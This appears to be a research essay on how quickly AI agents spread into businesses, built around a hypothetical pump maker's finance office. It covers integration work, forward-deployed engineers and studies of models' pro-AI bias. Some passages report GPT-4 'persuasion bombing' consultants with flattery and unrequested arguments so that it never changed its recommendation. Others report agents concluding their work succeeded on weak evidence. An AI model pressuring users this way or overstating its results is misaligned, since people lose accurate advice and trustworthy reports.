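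Amodei's spending plans are better evidence than his growth figures, because his company's survival depends on them. He thought the technology might be only a year or two away, but was less sure how soon trillions in revenue would follow, and said it could take one year, two, or at a stretch five. If Anthropic bought computing power on the assumption of $1 trillion in annual revenue and received $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. He therefore planned to buy less, which suggests he treats the adoption lag as real and its length as uncertain. Others in the industry seem to expect a lag too. Towards AI's *TAI #203* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are building or backing deployment operations staffed by consultants and forward-deployed engineers, who work inside customers' organisations to get products running.

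Patel and Amodei disagreed less than Patel's word "cope" suggests. Patel was willing to accept that diffusion would cause a slight slowdown. Amodei said he didn't believe AI had basically reached AGI, and that everyone in Washington would know if it had.

### The case for slow institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They divide the process into four stages: people invent new methods, turn them into products, adopt the products, and then change procedures, organisations, laws and norms to suit them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and the early stages need feedback from the later ones. *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after playing against itself for three hours. Waymo's self-driving cars, by contrast, have been in development for about twenty years, because their developers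 had to test each stage of the work on real roads.

Accounts payable is somewhere between chess and driving. Marlow could test an agent overnight on last year's invoices, but it would have to let the agent dispute real bills to find out how suppliers react.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that adoption has been as fast as it looks. In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI. Personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. But most people used generative AI so little that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. These figures are more than two years old and predate most work with agents, so they are less useful as a guide to current use than as a warning that user counts can overstate adoption.

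Second Thoughts suggests two replies that someone who expects fast adoption might make. AI may be flexible enough to fit itself to existing jobs, as Byrnes argues. Or a few adopters may ignore the obstacles and beat everyone else, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. Such competition would speed up adoption even if no AI persuaded a reluctant manager. A new pump company could run its accounts on agents from the first day because it would have no old routine to replace, much as new factories adopted electric motors more readily than old ones. But it would still need customers, who would care more about its pumps than about how it runs its accounts.

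The forecast of slow adoption is partly a recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will keep supervising AI closely, partly because poorly controlled systems would make too many errors to make business sense, but they also argue that regulation should help keep people in control. Anyone who expects firms to give up that supervision to save money should expect faster adoption than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

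The economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, reaches a similar view, though he is optimistic about the models. He concludes from research on technology adoption that technologies usually take longer to spread than even the most sophisticated observers expect. He thinks AI will spread faster than electricity did, but guesses that it will add only half a percentage point a year to economic growth, which would make an economy about 16 percent larger after thirty years than it would otherwise be.

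Cowen's main reason is that human bottlenecks become more important as AI improves. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the regulator's capacity to approve them becomes the limit. (One reply is that AI could also pick the best candidates, so the same number of approvals would do more good.) Sectors that are slow to change, many of them run or subsidised by government, also tend to make up a growing share of the economy because other things become cheaper.

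Cowen also uses the O-ring model, named after the part that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*, in which one weak step can spoil a whole job. Suppose an AI does four steps of a job and gets each right 99 percent of the time, while a person does the fifth and gets it right 80 percent of the time. The whole job goes right about 77 percent of the time (0.99⁴ × 0.8), and a perfect AI would raise that only to 80 percent. Cowen expects people to be the weak step fairly soon, so that much of the extra intelligence is wasted. His argument assumes the person stays. But the better the AI becomes, the more a firm would gain by replacing the person with it, and if that person's step is an approval, replacing them means letting the AI decide.

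### What the slow camp has said since mid-2026

The rapid progress of 2026 has not changed Narayanan and Kapoor's basic position, but they now state its limits more clearly. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In October he discussed the comparison with earlier technologies on The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). The episode's title echoes the original essay's distinction between the ability to think and the ability to make things happen.

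In November he helped found the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In the lab's announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than progress in capabilities will. They also list the pace of diffusion among the things that need better evidence.

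Other commentators have reported slow change in ordinary life. Nathan Lambert wrote in September that AI products remained marginal for most people and that society resists change more than it did in earlier eras (*When will average people feel AI's impact?*, 2026). Lee Vinsel, who writes the newsletter How to Think About Technology, told a conference of historians in November that people were adopting generative AI in an entirely normal way (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026). Both were mainly discussing everyday life rather than how firms install agents, so their observations are only loosely relevant to Marlow's finance office.

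### Which facts the two sides dispute

Sarma and colleagues call this disagreement the diffusion crux. A crux is a specific question whose answer would change people's forecasts, and here the question is how quickly AGI-level capabilities would transform the economy and society once they were achieved. This framing removes some of the apparent conflict, because Byrnes describes what would follow from AGI, while Narayanan allows that a discontinuity could overturn his forecast. Someone could consistently expect present AI to spread slowly and AGI to spread fast.

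There is still disagreement about whether greater AI capability would shorten the wait for other people. Sarma and colleagues describe a fast view, in which very capable systems would overcome adoption barriers themselves while competition between firms and countries pushed everyone to hurry. They also cite Tom Davidson's model of AI progress, in which even partial automation of mental work speeds up later adoption. In the slow view they describe, regulatory approval, liability, change management, physical infrastructure and public opposition would all cause delay "regardless of capability level".

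The evidence reviewed doesn't settle whether a capable enough AI would escape those delays. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up is much easier than reorganising a firm. In a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, which Mollick helped run, consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's range and substantially worse work on tasks outside it. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. A study of Danish workers found minimal economy-wide effects through early 2024. The tools in all three studies were far weaker than the agents of late 2026, so the results are better evidence about those tools than about what a capable AI could do.

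Both sides can also explain the missing economic gains. Those who expect slow diffusion can say that integration is slow, and those who expect fast diffusion can say that the economy is in the early, flat part of the productivity J-curve. Some advocates of fast diffusion add that we can't learn much from present measurements about systems that could clear their own bottlenecks. They may be right, but then nobody can test their forecast until such systems exist. Sarma and colleagues accept that settling the disagreement may require watching much more capable systems run into real barriers.

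Best Practice AI (2026) summarises a Stanford Digital Economy Lab study of 51 successful deployments, in which the same technology took weeks in some organisations and years in others. The study attributed the difference to how ready the organisation was rather than to the AI model. This is evidence against the view that slow adoption only reflects missing capability, but it doesn't show how a better model would have done. If an agent could have cleaned up the data and rewritten the procedures at the slow firms, some of them might also have finished in weeks. The sample also leaves out failed deployments, including any where the technology wasn't good enough.

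### A role that doesn't exist yet

Immigrants don't integrate immediately. Even simple immigration paperwork can take years to process in the United States, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *Exceptional by Design* (2025). William Kerr notes in *The Gift of Global Talent* (2019) that policies such as the H-1B visa programme give sponsoring firms and universities a particularly strong gatekeeping role. The IZA World of Labor's *Skill-based immigration, economic integration, and economic performance* reports that skilled immigrants, once admitted, do better in the labour market than people who come through family ties or on humanitarian grounds, but still face serious challenges. Byrnes could fairly reply that he means people who already have their papers and speak the language well. Such a person can be useful within weeks, but only after several gatekeepers have approved them.

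She also enters a role and a legal status that already exist. A new clerk at Marlow has a job title, a contract, a manager, a standard set of logins and a rule about what she may sign. The firm knows who must put right an honest mistake, and it can dismiss her and call the police if she steals. Employers, courts and insurers worked out these arrangements over a very long time, and every new clerk reuses them, so they are a kind of complementary investment that others have already made.

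For an agent, Marlow has to settle much of this itself, including whose login it uses, whether the software supplier or the clerk who was supposed to be watching answers for a payment to a fraudster, and whether the auditor can accept its signature. A more intelligent agent would make fewer mistakes, which would make these questions less pressing, but it couldn't answer them on the firm's behalf. Some legal scholars think the gap is large enough to need new law. Import AI, a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, describes a paper by researchers in Hong Kong and Houston who argue that AI systems' lack of legal rights is blocking AGI's economic benefits. They propose limited rights, like those companies have, partly to help integrate AI systems into the economy.

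The firm also has to check the AI's work. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 447* (2026), "Some Simple Economics of AGI" predicts that people's ability to benefit from a largely automated economy will depend on how well they monitor and verify what the machines do. A manager can supervise a new clerk partly because the clerk works at about the same speed as everyone else. If an agent prepares a month's payments in an hour, the manager still has to check them all.

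These obstacles should shrink as more firms deal with them. Once insurers offer standard policies for agents and auditors have standard tests, Marlow can copy what other firms do, and taking on an agent will become more like hiring a clerk. Agents could speed this up by drafting the contracts, access rules and tests, but at Marlow the agent under consideration would then be writing the terms of its own use.

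## Can AI agents do the integration work themselves?

AI agents can now do much of the technical integration work, especially between systems with good public documentation. They are less reliable at noticing their own mistakes. They also depend on people for access to company systems and for knowledge that nobody has written down.

At Marlow Pumps, somebody would have to take seven steps to connect the accounts-payable agent to the ledger and the warehouse:

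1. find the invoices, purchase orders and delivery records
2. read the documentation for each system's interface
3. write the connector, the code that passes data between the systems
4. obtain the credentials that let the connector in
5. test it on real invoices
6. handle exceptions, such as a single bill for three deliveries
7. monitor the connector once it is running

### Finding the data

Marlow's purchase orders might be in its ordering software, while half of its delivery records are in the warehouse manager's spreadsheet. An agent with access to both could search them, compare the column names and match records that list the same supplier under different names. Lorica (2026) reports in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* that a company called Lovelace says it has used AI to cut some data-preparation projects from months to days. Lorica also reports that Tottenham Hotspur,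 a football club, spent about two years consolidating customer records and replacing old systems before it launched an agent to answer fans' questions.

An agent can find two conflicting records more easily than it can tell which one is right. If the ledger and the ordering software hold different bank details for a foundry, someone at Marlow has to ring the foundry. Costa says assembling clean sources with the right permissions often takes more effort than any other part of a deployment.

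Benchmarks tend to leave this step out. ELT-Bench, for example, has 100 tasks in which an agent builds a data pipeline, a program that regularly collects data from several sources and puts it into a usable form. The agent is given the connection details, a description of each source table and a specification of the result. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) re-examined the benchmark and found that its faults had made agents look less capable than they were. But even a perfect score would not show that an agent could find a data source it hadn't been told about, such as the warehouse manager's spreadsheet.

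### Reading the documentation

Vishnu Samavedula, a product manager at the payments company Stripe, asked Claude Code to connect Stripe to Salesforce, a widely used sales management system. When a salesperson closed a deal, the connection was supposed to create a payment page and later copy the payment status back to Salesforce. The agent's first version failed. It left out a setting that Salesforce requires for calls to outside systems, used the wrong field names and relied on a field that didn't exist. Getting it to work took five more attempts over a couple of hours.

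The rule about the missing setting was in the documentation, but in the middle of a paragraph about something else. Samavedula then wrote files that stated such rules directly, and with these the agent did the same job in minutes. This was one person's informal trial, and he still had to check company-specific details, such as the account name and where to log errors.

Agents also learn from outdated documentation. Stripe's *Developer keynote* reported that agents consistently recommend a needlessly complex way of taking payments, probably because their training data includes old guides and forum posts that recommend it. An engineer can make the same mistake, but agents repeat it across thousands of projects.

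AI agents do much worse with languages that have little public code. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) tested five models on 100 real tasks in the language Salesforce customers use to define agents. The best model solved 25 percent of them, given three attempts at each, and no model solved any task that involved writing an agent from scratch. The models had no worked examples to follow, so a firm that supplied some might get better results. Many companies run on software with similarly few public examples, including systems their own staff wrote years ago.

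### Writing the connector

Agents do best at writing connectors for well-documented products. *Alipay-PIBench* (Ying, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on adding Alipay, a Chinese payment service, to existing applications. Nine of the 18 tasks were to get payments working, and the rest were to make them safe, for example by ensuring that a repeated notification didn't count as a second payment. With Alipay's written guidance installed, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, met 91 percent of the requirements, and the weakest met 69 percent.

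These scores measure the share of requirements met, not the share of jobs finished. On a task with 33 requirements, a score of 91 percent leaves about three unmet, and one of those could be the check that stops a double refund. Liang and Ho write in *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?* that for a business on Stripe "a mostly correct integration is a failure". They built 11 test environments with real code and databases. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92 percent on four tasks that covered both the server and the customer's screen, while GPT-5.2 averaged 73 percent on two sets of exercises about particular Stripe features. Stronger models have since replaced both. Stripe and the owner of Alipay each tested agents on their own products, which they have good reason to make easy for agents to use.

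The lowest scores in the Alipay tests came from an application that took bookings online but settled payment offline. The agents had to add an online payment process as well as connect to one, and even the best model met only 71 percent of the requirements. Similarly, replacing the steam engine in early electric factories was much easier than rearranging the work around the new motors.

Old software is a common obstacle to integration because it may give a modern agent no way to connect until someone rewrites it. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that translated 12 features of an industrial system from Visual Basic 6, a language from the 1990s, into C#. The translation took about 59 minutes, cost $50.29 and reproduced 70 percent of the original behaviour. The agent did better on simple, well-defined features. At that price a firm could afford many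 attempts, but an engineer would still have to find and repair the other 30 percent.

### Getting credentials

A connector needs a password or digital key for every system it uses. An agent can fill in the request form, but someone with authority must decide what access to grant. A bank may also want to identify a person before it opens a connection to Marlow's account.

Rami Banna, who leads a Stripe product for setting up online services, says agents can now write integration code independently. But he writes in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that setting up accounts, managing credentials and connecting services are "still too hard for agents to do on their own". His product is meant to solve this by letting an agent open and configure services from 49 providers, with limited credentials and a spending cap for each provider.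 By default the agent works in a development environment, where mistakes can't affect customers.

Tools like this remove much of the form-filling. They work because somebody has decided in advance how much the agent may spend and which systems it may use. An agent that used a clerk's login could finish sooner, but only by bypassing whoever controls access.

### Testing and handling exceptions

Agents sometimes accept very weak evidence that their work is correct. In one of Liang and Ho's tasks, agents had to update Stripe software without changing what it did. Several tested the result with a customer number that didn't exist, received an error message and concluded that the software worked. In a better run, the agent created realistic test data first.

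*ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) shows how much an ordinary test can miss. Eleven models each wrote data pipelines for 40 tasks, attempting every task five times. An agent had up to three turns to get its pipeline right and could check it against one fixed batch of data. Kothari then reran the finished pipelines with the same records arriving late, twice, out of order or after a crash. A correct pipeline should produce the same final table every time.

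Depending on the model, 86 to 100 percent of the pipelines passed the fixed test. But of those that passed, 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 17 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 79 percent for Codestral, the weakest model, later produced a wrong table without any error message. At Marlow, for example, a warehouse system that crashed might send the day's delivery records again. A faulty connector could then record 400 castings when only 200 had arrived, and the accounts-payable agent would approve a bill for castings that Marlow never received.

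Kothari chose tasks that would expose this kind of fault and didn't warn the agents, so the rates don't show how often real connectors fail. Four practising engineers tried five of the tasks under the same instructions and also made mistakes. They mostly mishandled records that arrived out of order, while the models mostly mishandled duplicates. The sample of engineers was too small to show whether people or models did better overall.

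Warning an agent about the dangers helps, but less than one might hope. For one model, a warning cut silent errors from 48 to 11 percent but raised crashes from 9 to 37 percent, so the total failure rate fell only from 51 to 44 percent. The warning is still worthwhile because a crash is obvious immediately, while the finance office might not discover a wrong total until the end of the quarter.

Some exceptions depend on business knowledge. In Stripe's *Reading the signals*, an adviser who reviews large customers' integrations writes that those built by agents run well in a demonstration, but need to reflect what the money is supposed to do as well as how to move it. For instance, Marlow might hold back a tenth of each foundry's payment until its own engineers have inspected the castings. An agent that hadn't been told about this arrangement could pay every invoice in full and still pass every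 technical test.

Old systems contain many arrangements like this. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) covers moving programs from COBOL, a language still common on banks' mainframes, to Java. It describes behaviour that was never in the original design but has become part of the system over time. Firms also tend to have few test cases for unusual situations, so they often run the old and new systems side by side until they trust the replacement. The method uses agents to generate test cases that reach neglected parts of the code. These tests can reveal where the two systems differ, but someone who knows the business may have to judge whether the difference matters.

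### Monitoring the connector

Agents are well suited to routine monitoring. Marlow's agent could compare each day's payments with the bank statement and report any that didn't match. Letting the agent that wrote the connector also decide what to check would be riskier. If its code didn't account for duplicate deliveries, it may not check for them either.

Lorica reports that at Lyft, a ride-hailing company, staff who know customer support write the instructions for simple agents, engineers review them before release, and data scientists run the evaluations. Lyft also combines records of how the agents behave in use with separate tests. This takes more people than Marlow's finance office could spare, so a small firm would probably have to rely on its supplier for some of this work.

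### How one integration can help the next

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets different AI products use the same connection to a system. The system's owner sets up an MCP server, a program that lists the actions agents can take, such as "look up a delivery", and the information each action needs. An AI product fetches the list, and the model chooses an action. The server carries it out and returns the result in a standard form.

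Suppose Marlow has six business systems and wants to use four AI products with all of them. Without a shared standard, it might need 24 separate connectors. With MCP, it needs six servers, and each AI product needs support for the protocol, which its supplier can build once for all customers. A fifth AI product could use the same six servers. Each server therefore makes later AI products cheaper to adopt, even ones nobody had in mind when it was built. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype*, which analysed 138 practitioners' talks, found that mature MCP tools make it more attractive for firms to adapt existing systems rather than build new ones.

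Use of MCP has grown quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems often download the same software repeatedly, so the number of organisations using MCP is far smaller.

MCP gives agents a standard way to make requests, but each firm must still decide which requests to allow. According to the protocol's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), developers spend more integration time on authorisation than on anything else. The July 2026 version makes authorisation somewhat easier because each request now carries the name of the action where a company's network software can read it. Marlow could therefore let agents look up payments but block them from releasing any.

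Agents can also reuse knowledge about how to do a job. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, templates and examples, that an agent can open when a task needs it. Stripe offers a plugin that combines its MCP server with a set of skills and updates them automatically. Automatic updates let a supplier correct outdated advice without waiting for a new model.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had selected and checked. With the skills, the average success rate rose from 34 to 51 percent. On finance and economics tasks it rose from 19 to 33 percent, which still left two thirds of the tasks unsolved. In the Alipay tests, the company's skill added 10 percentage points on average and helped most where a model had done badly without it.

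If agents could write good skills, they might learn from each integration how to do the next one with little human help. The evidence for this is weak so far. Li and colleagues asked three of the agents to write their own skills before starting a task, and their success rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, and sometimes the instructions it wrote were wrong but sounded certain.

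*EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents write better instructions after trying a job. On 100 tasks, agents summarised what they had learned from a first run before starting a fresh one. The results were mixed, and the paper concluded that the benefits were "selective and cost-sensitive". Samavedula's approach may be more dependable, because he tells the agent to record a lesson after a person has found the mistake.

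### Why AI companies are hiring people to install AI

Companies that make capable agents are paying thousands of forward-deployed engineers and other staff to help customers install the agents. In *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*, Orosz (2025) traces the engineers' role to the data company Palantir, which had more forward-deployed engineers than software engineers until 2016.

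In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate deployment company with more than $4 billion of initial investment. It agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm, to gain about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. A second acquisition brought the total to hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). In June, Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), committed $1 billion to a similar group. Microsoft followed in July with Frontier Company, a $2.5 billion business that would place 6,000 industry and engineering experts with customers.

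The headline numbers probably overstate the hiring. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, reports that Frontier Company looks like a reorganisation of existing consulting teams, that its staff will include salespeople, and that some of the money may not be new. AWS is also filling some posts with existing employees, according to Quartz (2026).

The obvious explanation for this spending is that human integration work is still the bottleneck. The suppliers already use their own agents on these projects, and Amazon says agents speed up every phase while "human engineers verify and guide". Even so, Quartz reports that AWS will send each customer five or six engineers for cycles of about 45 days, or roughly eight months of one person's work per cycle. Amazon also says its approach cuts deployments "from months to days", which is hard to reconcile with a 45-day cycle unless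 each cycle includes several deployments or most of the time goes on something other than building.

Alternatively, agents may be saving a lot of work while demand grows even faster. Suppose an integration takes an engineer 100 days and 1,000 customers want one. The supplier needs 100,000 engineer-days. If agents cut the work to 40 days and the lower price attracts 5,000 customers, the supplier needs 200,000 engineer-days and has to double its staff, even though agents have removed 60 percent of the work on each project.

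Headcount alone can't show which explanation is right. A better measure would be how the number of engineer-days needed for similar deployments changes from year to year. Mahesh Kumar, the marketing chief of a data-software company, argues in TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?* that continued demand for these engineers is a sign of an immature product. He expects suppliers to need fewer of them as they turn past projects into reusable connectors and tests. AWS seems to be planning for something similar. CIO Dive reports that its engineers are meant to stay only at first, while the AI agents keep running in the customer's business.

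The engineers' duties suggest that both explanations are partly right. OpenAI's projects begin with a study of where AI would be most valuable. Its engineers then choose a few workflows with the customer's managers before building anything. Forward-deployed engineers also help win customers, as Orosz notes, so a supplier might employ them even if its agents could write every connector. The hiring is therefore fairly weak evidence that agents can't do the technical work, but stronger evidence that most large customers still want people to help them decide what to build and how to change their work around it.

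### What practitioners still find hard

Costa attributes the failure of AI projects to what he calls the Deployment Wall. A project has to get through six stages: choosing a model, integration, governance, redesigning the work, getting staff to use the product, and producing a measurable benefit. Some projects fail at each stage, so few complete all six, even when the losses at each stage are moderate.

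If 60 percent of projects got through each stage, for example, fewer than 5 percent would get through all six (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). If agents raised the pass rate for integration to 95 percent and the other five rates stayed the same, the share that succeeded would rise only to about 7 percent. These percentages are invented, and Costa's own are illustrative too. The calculation also assumes that the stages are independent, but an agent that integrated a system quickly and cheaply would leave a firm more time and money for the other stages.

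The choice of model matters more than Costa claims. Costa argues that it hardly matters because the leading models have converged, but on the Alipay tasks the best model met 91 percent of the requirements and the fifth-best met 75 percent. The differences in Kothari's tests were larger. A firm that let a weaker model write its connectors could end up with many more hidden errors.

Practitioners support Costa's broader point that much of the difficulty lies outside the model. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype*, which draws on practitioner talks from September 2024 to September 2025, found that some projects failed because they didn't meet a business need, while others had trouble connecting tools, frameworks and memory. Successful teams often began with simple tasks and gave agents more autonomy only as testing and experience justified it. The speakers' complaints about unreliable models are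 now partly out of date. A badly chosen project would still fail with a better model, although a capable agent might help a team find that out sooner.

Lorica's cases from 2026 show how much agents still depend on earlier work. HEMA, a Dutch retailer, built its assistant on a catalogue it had maintained for years of its teams, systems and interfaces. Wood Mackenzie, a research and consulting firm, found that 88 percent of its AI trials had never reached widespread use, and built a shared platform so that each team wouldn't have to create its own tools for running agents. Some of those trials may not have been worth expanding. Most of Lorica's examples come from suppliers or the companies themselves.

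Agents can learn some undocumented procedures by watching how staff handle cases, then draft instructions for the staff to correct. AWS's engineers do something similar when they build what Amazon calls a knowledge graph, a structured record of what a customer's data mean and how they fit together. The graph stays with the customer after the engineers leave, so later agents don't have to work everything out again.

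Unclear ownership is harder for an agent to fix. At Marlow, purchasing and finance might both edit the list of suppliers, each assuming the other checks it. An agent could spot the conflicting entries, show how much they cost the firm and suggest that purchasing take charge of the list. But the two departments would still have to agree, and someone in purchasing would have to find time to maintain it.

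## Do AI systems recommend AI, and do managers follow the advice?

AI systems recommend AI very often. Researchers checked some of the systems' estimates against official records and found them too favourable to AI. People readily follow a chatbot's advice, even when it leaves them worse off. But most of the evidence about people comes from individuals who made one choice in one sitting, whereas a company usually needs several people, a budget and some months to approve an AI agent.

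If Marlow's finance director asks a chatbot about her backlog of expense claims, the answer speeds up adoption only if it favours AI more than a good human adviser would and she acts on it. Researchers have mostly studied these two conditions separately.

### AI at the top of the list

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for advice on investments, fields of study, careers and start-ups. They used 20 questions, such as "What are the top 5 job roles right now?", each worded in five ways. The models answered each of the 100 prompts with five ranked recommendations.

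AI appeared in 75 percent of the lists. When it appeared, its average position was 1.23, so it usually came first. Nearly every list of start-up ideas or subjects to study included it, compared with 61 percent of career lists and 41 percent of investment lists.

The researchers call this result prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. It would be strange, for example, to leave AI off a list of promising start-up sectors in 2026. The wording of the prompts probably also made AI appear more often. Every prompt asked for the best or most promising options at the moment, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite other work which found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often. Models might recommend AI less often in response to a plain question, such as how a pump manufacturer should handle expense claims.

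### Estimates that researchers could check

To measure bias against known answers, the researchers used the standard wages listed on the forms American employers file to hire skilled foreign workers on H-1B visas. They matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs in the same occupation, industry, state, year and wage level, then asked the models to estimate the salaries. On average, the models overestimated the AI salaries by 11 percent and the others by 3.5 percent.

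A follow-up used 495 matched pairs of AI and non-AI jobs. The AI jobs paid 2.7 percent more than their counterparts, but changing only the job title to the AI one raised the models' salary estimates by 10.2 percent. This is pro-AI bias in the strict sense, a tendency to rate AI-related options higher than the facts warrant. The test replaced whole titles rather than adding the word "AI", so other differences between the titles may explain some of the effect.

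To check whether the models simply overrate anything high-tech, Trabelsi and colleagues asked them to estimate how many degrees and certificates university programmes award each year, and compared AI programmes only with other computing programmes, such as cybersecurity and computer science. Relative to the true numbers, the models' estimates were 28 percent higher for AI programmes than for the others. The gap fell to 15 percent among programmes with a record from the year before, which suggests that it was especially large for new AI programmes. All 11 models leaned towards AI in both this test and the salary test.

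None of the study's tests involved a firm's decision to adopt AI. The researchers also ran the models without web search and, where possible, with reasoning turned off or down. A finance director's chatbot would probably search for prices and reviews before answering. That might correct some of the error, or it might just turn up more enthusiastic articles about AI.

A bias as large as the one in the salary test would matter mostly in close decisions. Suppose an agent costs Marlow £40,000 a year and would save £38,000. If a model overstates the saving by 7 percent, roughly the excess that the title swap produced, it reports £40,660 and the agent seems to pay for itself. If the true saving is £30,000, the model reports £32,100, which is still less than the agent costs. But a model's error about savings could be much larger than its error about salaries. Models could also understate the saving,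 because they learn about AI from text written before their training ended and may underrate agents released since.

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several causes for the bias but didn't test them. Public writing associates AI with growth and the future. Developers usually tell a model that it is an AI assistant and train it to give answers people find helpful and ambitious. As models produce more of the text online, later models may learn the same bias from it.

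### Questions closer to a company's choice

*BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a question closer to what a firm would ask. Ten models rated their agreement with the statement that AI-assisted hiring is better than human-only hiring at identifying top candidates, and separately with the reverse statement. Each model answered 720 times across 12 languages. Strong agreement with the pro-AI statement scored +2 and strong disagreement −2, with the signs switched for the reverse statement, so a model with no preference would average zero. All ten models favoured AI-assisted hiring on average, with scores from 0.29 to 1.04.

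Most of that preference came from disagreement with the case for humans alone. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 0.07, close to neutral, on the statement that AI-assisted hiring is better, but 1.00 on the reverse statement. A personnel manager who asked it whether to bring in AI might get a balanced answer, but it would disagree with a manager who proposed doing without AI.

AI-assisted hiring may be better, and it keeps a human involved, so this result shows a preference rather than a proven error. Guey and colleagues still advise practitioners to keep it in mind when they ask models about adopting AI in personnel work. They also found that all ten models preferred remote work to office work and a four-day week to a five-day one. The preference for AI could therefore be part of a wider tendency to favour whatever sounds modern.

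A study of business strategy supports this. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested models on seven common dilemmas and found that they mostly chose the fashionable side whatever the company's circumstances. Levina compares the models to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant". One fashionable answer was augmentation over automation, the view that AI should help staff rather than replace them. If that holds for Marlow, a chatbot would readily recommend an agent that prepares payments for the clerks, but would be slower to recommend one that releases payments without them. This would speed up adoption but limit how much work AI took over from staff.

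How the director phrases her question could reverse the answer. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks, from estimating air traffic to recommending music. Every model trusted the human more on average, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then showed the models ten predictions by each, along with the correct answers, and asked them to bet on either the human or the algorithm. One of the two, chosen at random, was right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, so a good judge would have picked the algorithm in half the trials. When the task was to predict students' performance or criminals' reoffending, the models picked the algorithm about 70 percent of the time.

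Those eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and the smaller ones were more inconsistent. But the bet resembles the choice a firm makes after a trial. If Marlow's director asked in general terms whether to trust software with invoices, models like these would probably tell her to trust an experienced clerk instead, but if she pasted in a month of results for the clerk and the agent, they might choose the agent even where the clerk did better. She could avoid that by counting the errors herself.

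### Consultants who argued with GPT-4

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned GPT-4's recommendations. The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies when consultants questioned its suggestions.

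When a consultant asked GPT-4 to justify its answer, it typically added more statistics supporting its first conclusion. Under further questioning, its replies included apologies, compliments and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. If the consultant persisted, the replies used a wider mix of arguments about credibility, logic and partnership. Kellogg and her colleagues call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested analysis could overwhelm consultants and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

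Walsh reports that the study had 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244. Walsh describes the 72 as people who tried to validate the model's output, so they may be a subset of the 244.

The education writer Stephen Downes fairly objects that the study used OpenAI's 2023 model and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If several brands were reasonable investments, a competent analyst would have kept defending their choice too. The main finding is also about the model's replies, so it is weaker evidence of how often consultants gave in or whether they were wrong to.

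It does show why questioning a chatbot is a poor way to check it. If Marlow's director doubts the set-up cost in a chatbot's comparison, she will learn more from a supplier's written quotation than from asking the chatbot whether it is sure. Randazzo and colleagues also recommend fact-checking outside the chat and suggest having a separate AI system criticise the first one's output. A second system could catch an arithmetic mistake, but it might well miss a bias towards AI, since all 11 models in the pro-AI bias study had the same bias.

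### A chatbot with something to sell

The best evidence on whether people follow AI advice comes from an experiment with savings plans. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had participants choose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. Each fund charged a fixed commission β on every payment and took a share α of the final value. For a regular payment *x*, the investor ended up with

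final value = (*x* − β)(1 − α) × *G*

where *G* depends only on how the index performed. Because *G* is the same for both funds, one of them is better in every possible market, and *x* determines which.

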